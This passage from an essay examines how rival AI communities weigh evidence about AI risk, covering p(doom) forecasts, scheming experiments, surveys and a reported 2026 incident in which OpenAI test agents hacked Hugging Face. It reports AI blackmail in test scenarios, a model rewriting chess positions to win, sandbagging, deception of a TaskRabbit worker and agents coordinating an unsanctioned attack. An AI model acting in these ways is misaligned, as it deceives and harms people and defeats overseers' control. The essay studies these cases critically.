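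Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both appeared on the podcast in the first half of 2024. LeCun said that engineers had made jet engines safe by improving them over decades and would do the same with AI. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

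The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them fundamental. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the four disagreements that aren't fundamental all depend on it. The second is whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, or whether a catastrophe would leave no second chance. The third is whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger they couldn't recover from.

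Researchers can measure how quickly AI improves and test whether one system can stop another. The third disagreement is harder to settle, even though the models labelled it factual, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every past countermeasure and still disagree about whether any of them is relevant.

In 2023, Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed even more plainly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as unscientific because they contain no testable hypothesis, a standard that would also exclude his own forecast that technology and markets will bring unlimited abundance. Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI system might deceive its operators and escape. Koçak and colleagues admit that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about whether a given method or estimate is a good reason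 to believe something, so we can't tell from their figures how common the second kind is.

Both the sample and the coding have weaknesses. One host chose all the guests, so they can't represent the four communities. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the models inferred at least one premise that the guest never stated. Value judgements were the type of premise guests most often left unstated, and a model that supplies a charitable one could hide a real conflict. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries written by language models and didn't check the later comparisons between guests. The main finding is still plausible, partly because an adversarial collaboration between opposed experts reached a similar one.

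### Documented harms

AI ethics researchers rely most on evidence of harms that have already happened. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the error rates of face-analysis programs, and anyone with the photographs and the programs could repeat the test. Wrongful arrests can also be checked, since each has a victim, a date and a police file. Courts can award damages based on such evidence, and it limits how much a speaker can exaggerate.

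Safety researchers object to requiring documented harms as evidence, because nobody would be left to document an extinction. They argue that a government that acts only on recorded harms will always act after the first victims, which is tolerable for a biased hiring program but not for a harm that kills everyone. They are also worried about future systems, which the record of past harms doesn't cover.

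This objection became a policy dispute when opponents of early regulation began asking for evidence first. Andreessen's investment firm published an article called "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". A group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson also called for science- and evidence-based policy, so the demand didn't come only from people with money in the industry.

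Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agreed that policy needs evidence but argued that too high a standard makes governments neglect whatever is hard to study. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that governments begin with rules that help people identify, study and debate AI's risks, and said stricter rules could be decided on later.

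The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that the demand for evidence of extinction risk from AI is one. By the mid-1960s, tobacco companies were asking for more evidence that smoking causes cancer when they already had strong evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction. The proposed remedy, requiring companies to report what their AI systems do, doesn't depend on the comparison. It should also appeal to ethics researchers, because companies would have to report discrimination as well as escapes.

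Acting on documented harms also requires forecasting. A legislator who bans a hiring program because it discriminated last year is predicting that it would discriminate again next year. That prediction is much safer than one about superintelligence because the program, the employers and the applicants will be nearly the same. The two communities disagree about how far beyond the documented record a reasonable person may extrapolate.

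### Forecasts and p(doom)

Safety advocates often state their conclusions as a p(doom), or personal probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of 0 per cent from LeCun, about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, and nearly 100 per cent from Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. It calls them "guesstimates" and makes no predictions from them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate the number, and people also differ about what "doom" includes. One person may count only extinction, while another also counts a permanent loss of human control.

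Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using probability estimates of AI extinction in a July 2024 newsletter essay. They described three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. An astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI system will do. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how good a forecaster's judgement is about an event that has never happened. They concluded that governments shouldn't restrict what people do based on numbers that citizens have no reason to accept.

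Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters disagree as widely as any two people in this dispute. One puts the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years at 99 per cent, the other puts it at 1 per cent, and both think the risk is the same every year. An observer who considers them equally likely to be right then sees five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 79 per cent on the first forecast and almost 100 per cent on the second, so the observer's confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent.

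Defenders of p(doom) reply that officials have to decide anyway, and that a minister who rejects all the numbers and does nothing is acting as if the risk were low. A stated probability at least lets others see how worried the speaker is and ask what would change the figure. This is a good reason to state a number in an argument but a much weaker reason to base a law on one, because the minister could choose measures that make sense at both 1 per cent and 50 per cent, such as keeping models under test away from other companies' computers.

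Skeptics also make forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their thesis as partly a prediction about the foreseeable future. As a review in Jotwell explains, they distinguish the invention of a technology from its development into products and from its diffusion, the slow process by which people and institutions come to use it. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. This approach makes sense for AI's effect on law firms or hospitals. It fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 less well, because the agents harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them internally, before anyone had adopted them.

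Older claims about what AI can't do need dates for the same reason. In a survey published in February 2025, one AI expert wrote that language models lacked the reasoning ability to produce new knowledge and had no motives of their own. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had found and used an unreported software flaw. The claim about new knowledge is now out of date, but people still argue about whether models have motives. Another respondent doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI. This is an untested forecast about all future systems, and it deserves as much suspicion as a p(doom) of 99 per cent.

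### Experiments that elicit misconduct

Since about 2023, safety researchers have tried to replace speculation with experiments. They put a model in a situation where lying, cheating or resisting shutdown would help it reach a goal, and record what it does. They use "scheming" to mean a model's covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want it to have. In one of the more alarming results, a model found evidence of an employee's affair in a fictional company's emails and used it to blackmail him.

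*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised the apes like children were delighted. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which was sixteen signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Funding for the field then collapsed.

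Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that exaggerates the findings. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, described the model hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and it did, which might show only that models follow instructions.

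They also suggest a useful test for the many experiments that give a model two conflicting goals and a menacing story, such as an order to finish a task at all costs followed by an order to shut down. A researcher could keep the conflict but change the story, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the original result would be evidence of confusion about instructions rather than of danger.

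Summerfield and colleagues say their critique is stronger in some cases than in others. They accept that OpenAI's o3 model cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of its games. They also remark that most of the papers came from a small, tight-knit group who already expected superintelligence to arrive soon. That remark is about motives, but they also point to specific faults that readers can check. All twelve researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and called for better experiments because they took the risks seriously, so their critique is hard to dismiss as an attack from outside.

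Safety researchers have a reasonable answer to the objection that their scenarios are contrived. Crash tests show what happens in a crash but not how often drivers crash. Similarly, one clear case of blackmail by a model refutes the claim that models are incapable of it, and the researchers who ran an experiment on insider trading described their result as an "existence proof". Such cases don't show how models usually behave, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of it.

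The language is harder to defend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, said in an interview quoted by Prospect that "we're catching our AIs lying" and that "we're pretty sure they knew" the statements were false. It is easy to verify that a statement is false, but the claim that the model knew it was false needs separate evidence. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison is apt for a chatbot in a fictional office, but less reassuring for an agent with access to real computers, which can do real harm while playing a role.

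### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the nonprofit's staff and a contractor from another safety group, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. People in all four communities agreed that the attack was important, but they took it as evidence of different things.

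Safety advocates saw the incident as confirming their warnings. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still didn't know how to prevent one. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Häggström called the incident the "clearest warning shot so far". He was responding to a Live Science article in which cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley objected to the word "rogue" because the models had only pursued the goal that OpenAI gave them. Häggström replied that this pursuit of a given goal was exactly the danger. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips destroys the world to get more material while still following its instructions.

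People closer to the ethics community saw a company trying to avoid blame. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the critic Eryk Salvaggio listed decisions that people had made: OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test, given it some tasks that no model had ever solved, and failed to watch what it did. He called the result "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" According to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also condemned the press coverage.

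Skeptics complained mostly about language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a popular account of three secret "AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reprinted a reply by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Seth objected that agents don't feel, want or die, and that writing as if they did distracts from OpenAI's careless testing. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) made a similar complaint and added that people shouldn't describe commercial companies as if they were neutral laboratories. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) accused journalists of repeating the industry's advertising.

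Some went further and suspected a publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by the columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports this view from several people on Bluesky, and Häggström heard it from an academic computer scientist. It is the least credible reading. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, and several US authorities went on to investigate OpenAI. A company seeking publicity would be unlikely to choose a stunt that carried those risks.

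People who want rapid AI development to continue drew practical lessons from the incident. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open models as a defence, because Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models against its attackers and had turned to Chinese open ones. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. On this view, a small, comprehensible accident is a valuable chance to learn, and banning whole categories of experiments would waste it. The comparison depends on the next accident also being recoverable, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about two years earlier.

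Most of these readings are compatible, because a developer can be to blame for what an agent does and the agent can still be dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for scheming, told Scientific American that a developer has to be able to contain what it builds, and Salvaggio would surely agree. Seth was right that "civilization" implies far more than the evidence supports. But when he wrote that agents do what their code tells them to do, he implied too much control. No programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, as even Salvaggio, who dislikes the word "rogue", plainly says.

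People still disagree about whether competent precautions would be enough as models improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, which supports the optimists. Häggström noted that Anthropic had since admitted to three incidents of its own, the earliest in April, which makes it harder to blame one careless company. Higgins pointed out that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Repeating the test with the safeguards on, with tasks that a model can solve and with someone watching, would be more informative than further debate about the word "rogue".

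The incident also weakens Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because researchers didn't write a script to tempt the models into attacking Hugging Face. But it happened during a hacking test with some impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents would attack anyone during ordinary work.

### Who counts as an expert

When people can't judge the evidence for themselves, they ask who the experts are. In *Exploring Expanding Expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos examined how "prestigious commentators" such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk came to shape the discussion of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. They were famous for achievements in other fields, and their authority expanded to include AI.

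The criticism that people who warn of extinction are outsiders to AI was stronger before 2023, when Hinton and Bengio began warning of it publicly. Both helped invent the methods behind today's systems. But knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on computer security or on how governments behave in a crisis, and any estimate of extinction risk depends on both. This limit applies equally to LeCun's reassurances. Ethics researchers can fairly add that a tenant rejected by screening software knows things about it that its engineers don't.

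Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether doubters are unfamiliar with the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to behave like agents that resist control. Many hardly knew the safety literature. For example, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

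People who knew the concept worried more, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

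Field's own experiment supports this doubt. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions. A short extract is a weak treatment, but a good explanation should have had some effect if ignorance were the main problem.

The sample is also small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Field's averages for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the other respondents, so each side could accuse the other of not knowing the relevant material.

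In a much larger survey, University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and presents this as a correction to alarming headlines. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent).

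Respondents gave their main worry, and they may have others. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction in forty years may well be more worried about fraud this year. Bias is at 4.5 per cent in the same table, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are unconcerned about it. Other surveys, which used different questions, give a very different picture of the field.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
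|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Field | How likely is a catastrophic outcome? | Roughly 40% put it above 10% |
| Field | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Field | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| University College London | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk; 4.0% named alignment and control |

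At least a fifth of Field's respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. Holding both views is reasonable, but campaigners on either side could quote only one of them. All three surveys predate the July 2026 break-in, so they can't show what AI researchers think now.

### Forum posts and peer review

The communities also publish their evidence in different places. AI ethics conferences peer-review their papers, whereas much safety research appears first on LessWrong, on a company's website or as a preprint, released before review. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues found that none of the main studies of scheming had yet passed formal peer review. Skeptics and accelerationists make many of their arguments in newsletters and on podcasts, which have no peer review.

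Safety researchers defend publishing before peer review mainly because it is faster. A journal may take a year to publish a paper, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model the paper describes. Publishing quickly also lets critics respond sooner. Summerfield and colleagues, whose own critique first appeared as a preprint, praise the field for releasing its data and code.

Forum comments don't fully replace peer review, because a writer can ignore a hostile commenter but may not get published after ignoring a hostile reviewer. LessWrong commenters also tend to share the forum's assumptions, so they are good at finding mistakes in a calculation but less likely to ask why the calculation matters. Peer review has a similar weakness because editors choose reviewers from the field, so a paper on bias usually goes to people who study bias.

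Caveats also disappear quickly when researchers publish in this way. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's company, published a post about whether a Claude model could tell when it was being tested, and said at the start that the analysis was less rigorous than in the company's published papers. Other people then cited the post widely. A reviewer might have asked for more work before publication, but could not have stopped anyone from overstating the result afterwards.

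Neither journal review nor forum discussion is adequate for much of the most important evidence. Reviewers and forum readers could not have checked METR's account of the July attack against the original records, because OpenAI held those records and decided what METR could investigate.

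## Attempts to agree on common tests

People who distrust each other's evidence can still cooperate. They may sign the same petition for different reasons, or work under a common name that each understands differently. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their minds is much harder. People in the AI dispute have tried all three, and it is easy to mistake a shared petition or name for agreement about evidence.

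### Joint action against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry all signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's newsletter remarked on how unexpected it was to see Bannon and Rice on the same letter. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent signatories at the launch. The total later passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's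 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) had different reasons for signing. The organisers' introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who feared for the "operating system of human civilization", and Prince Harry, who wanted AI to serve humanity and not replace it.

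A computer scientist who fears extinction and a trade unionist who fears mass unemployment can support the same ban, but they would probably disagree about when to lift it. Proof that a superintelligent system would stay under control might satisfy the computer scientist, but it wouldn't help people who lost their jobs to the system. The unionist could still appeal to the condition that lifting the ban requires public support.

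The statement does not define "broad scientific consensus", including how many scientists would have to agree, whether sociologists count, and what experiment could persuade them. This vagueness is sensible in a petition, because every added detail would have meant fewer signatures. But a government that adopted the ban would have to settle these questions, which the signatories have not begun to do.

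### Boundary objects and trading zones

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer explained how people can cooperate without consensus. They studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors and trappers. The biologists wanted evidence about evolution, many amateurs wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the trappers wanted to earn money. An animal skin with a label giving the place and date was useful to all of them. Star and Griesemer called specimens, field notes and maps boundary objects because each group could use them for its own purposes while everyone recognised them as the same things.

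The historian Peter Galison studied the settings in which such exchanges happen and called them trading zones, borrowing from anthropologists' accounts of peoples who trade goods they value differently. In his best-known example, American physicists and radio engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicists understood electromagnetic fields, and the engineers had practical ways to calculate a device's output from its input. They developed a simplified common language for the job, which Galison compared to a pidgin, without adopting each other's whole outlook. Some of the physicists later used the engineers' methods in particle theory.

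The radar researchers also had a common test, since a radar set either detects an aircraft or doesn't. Nobody has such a clear test for "AI safety". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) treats the term as a boundary object and compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) covers audits and harms such as discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's.

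A vague term can still be useful. President Biden's 2023 executive order used "safety" for everything from civil rights to biosecurity, and each department could carry out its own part. But a regulator who must approve or refuse a single model has to decide what to do when those meanings conflict.

A shared term can also hide disagreement. Wang gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which are mostly about competition. Calling them a safety measure makes it easy to overlook that rivalry with China may itself make a catastrophe more likely. Wang argues that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" can serve commercial and political interests and shut down debate. Kamala Harris, then vice president, reopened that debate at Britain's AI summit in 2023 by asking whether a deepfake isn't "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with it.

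### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out which evidence would change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, organised one on AI after its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-term questions) spent months trying to persuade each other with little success. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

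The follow-up ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the Institute published the results in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of eleven in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all given extinction less than a 1 per cent chance. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

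The participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator. In these calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and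 none raised them, but three of the six gave this political response as their reason.

Participants and organisers also thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's mind about the risk. They turned 37 into formal questions, with some overlap, and nearly all of these will have an answer by 2030. Everyone estimated the chance of a yes and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the answer were yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how likely each person would think a catastrophe was if the answer were no. The table gives medians for six questions.

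| By 2030 | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk after yes / no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
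| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic's view would not shift at all if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to their peers. More likely, participants assumed that people who reason well would change their minds only for good evidence. Either way, the finding shows why community sorting matters. If two groups trust different people, the same news can persuade one group without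 reaching the other from a source it trusts.

### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each question would narrow the gap between two opponents. If *q* is the chance that the answer is yes, the expected gap is *q* × (gap after a yes) + (1 − *q*) × (gap after a no). Their formal ranking used a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities.

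The question about METR was expected to reduce disagreement the most. One typical pair of opponents, called Blake and Yael in the study, began 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes, meaning that the dangerous abilities had appeared, would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly any more. A no would narrow it to 19.2 points. Their combined forecasts put the chance of a yes at 22 per cent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, roughly 5 per cent less than the original gap.

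Ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain much of this. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's case much as its supporters would have. Both groups also expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88 per cent. They disagreed far more about what would follow, as did the podcast guests whose causal claims and forecasts Koçak and colleagues compared. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

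The two groups also started from opposite assumptions about what needs explaining. Skeptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought that many would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, the skeptics' reasoning gives about a 3 per cent chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives about 97 per cent. Little that happens by 2030 will show which approach is right.

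The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The median skeptic put the chance of a set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. Several skeptics also found even their own estimates alarmingly high, and one called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk". People whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 may therefore still agree that governments should act.

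The conditional forecasts are unreliable and may be a poor guide to what would change participants' minds. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters, the second much worse than the first. Concerned participants' median risk estimate, assuming the answer was yes, was 37 per cent when they had ten minutes to answer and 17 per cent when they had an hour. They also often predicted that new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some then lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention.

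The study also had too few people, eleven on each side, to rank most of the questions reliably. A version of it has since appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

### Which questions have answers so far

By December 2026 the answer to the question about mathematics was effectively yes. A yes required AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The next day the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct. A panel from Open Philanthropy would still have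 to agree formally that AI supplied the key pieces, but it could hardly refuse, since Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end.

The skeptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group had. But the groups' own forecasts implied that neither should change its mind much, and that the concerned group should become slightly less worried. Participants gave those answers in ten minutes in 2023, and may feel differently now that the outcome has occurred.

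The question about a developer disabling a power-seeking system is harder to judge. The definition of power-seeking includes hacking on a system's own initiative, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and stopping a test may not count as trying to disable or destroy the model. A concerned participant and a skeptic could easily answer differently, even though they had agreed on the wording.

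METR's investigation of the attack covered how the agents behaved and coordinated. It did not establish that they could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild, so it doesn't settle the question about METR either.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts expected it in 2030 and superforecasters, the more skeptical group, in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust skeptics less about when AI will gain new abilities, but it is little evidence about whether AI would then kill anyone.

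### Common ground between two forecasts

Two widely read works of April 2025 reached opposite conclusions about AI's near future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected slow change over decades. That July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

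Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the resulting joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk that November. By "strong AGI" they meant AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They made eleven points:

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
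| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it without long feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI will soon match experts on most existing ones | How much this shows about real jobs |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | When it will arrive |
| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether it will be far greater |
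| Alignment | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not control them on its own | Whether it might safely do so later |
| Transparency | Companies should disclose safety measures and accept independent audits | – |
| Government | Officials need the expertise to follow AI's progress | – |
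| Use in the economy | Wider use is generally good | How quickly it will happen |
| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether AI that improves itself would cause one |

This is considerable agreement, especially about policy, but some of it depended on dates that have since moved. When the statement appeared, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published an update in which the forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All five people who wrote the joint statement had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which looks far too cautious after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

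They also disagree about how to reason. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a middle ground is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

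Both sides promised to develop measurements that would show early on which future was coming. If they succeed, they will have a real agreement about evidence. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a related project in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They propose testing AI on real-world tasks as well as benchmarks, and they plan to test how far AI can automate AI research. The 18 authors include Narayanan and Helen Toner but none of the three from *AI 2027*, so this may not be the promised collaboration. Still, a test of automated research bears directly on the central dispute, provided that both sides say beforehand which result would count against them.

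### Two standing institutions

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned after Britain's 2023 summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

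The report draws on more than one camp. Advisers to the first full edition, in January 2025, included Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as Narayanan and Alondra Nelson. But Gebru, Bender, Yudkowsky and Andreessen, the least compromising people in the dispute, did not contribute.

The report acknowledges disagreement, most clearly about loss of control, where it notes that experts differ greatly on how likely it is. But it rarely attaches names or numbers to the positions, and it doesn't explain what would change anyone's mind or how to tell, five years from now, who was right. It also makes no policy recommendations, so governments with opposed policies can more easily accept it.

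The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, has members instead of government nominees. It held its first two conferences in Paris, in February 2025 and February 2026. A conference is closer to Galison's trading zone than to a joint report, because speakers can present rival views without agreeing on a text. But, as with Bo and colleagues' survey, the people least willing to cooperate, especially accelerationists, are unlikely to take part. The association can therefore help willing researchers find one another, but its conferences can't show whether the rest could ever agree on a test.

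### The case against bridging

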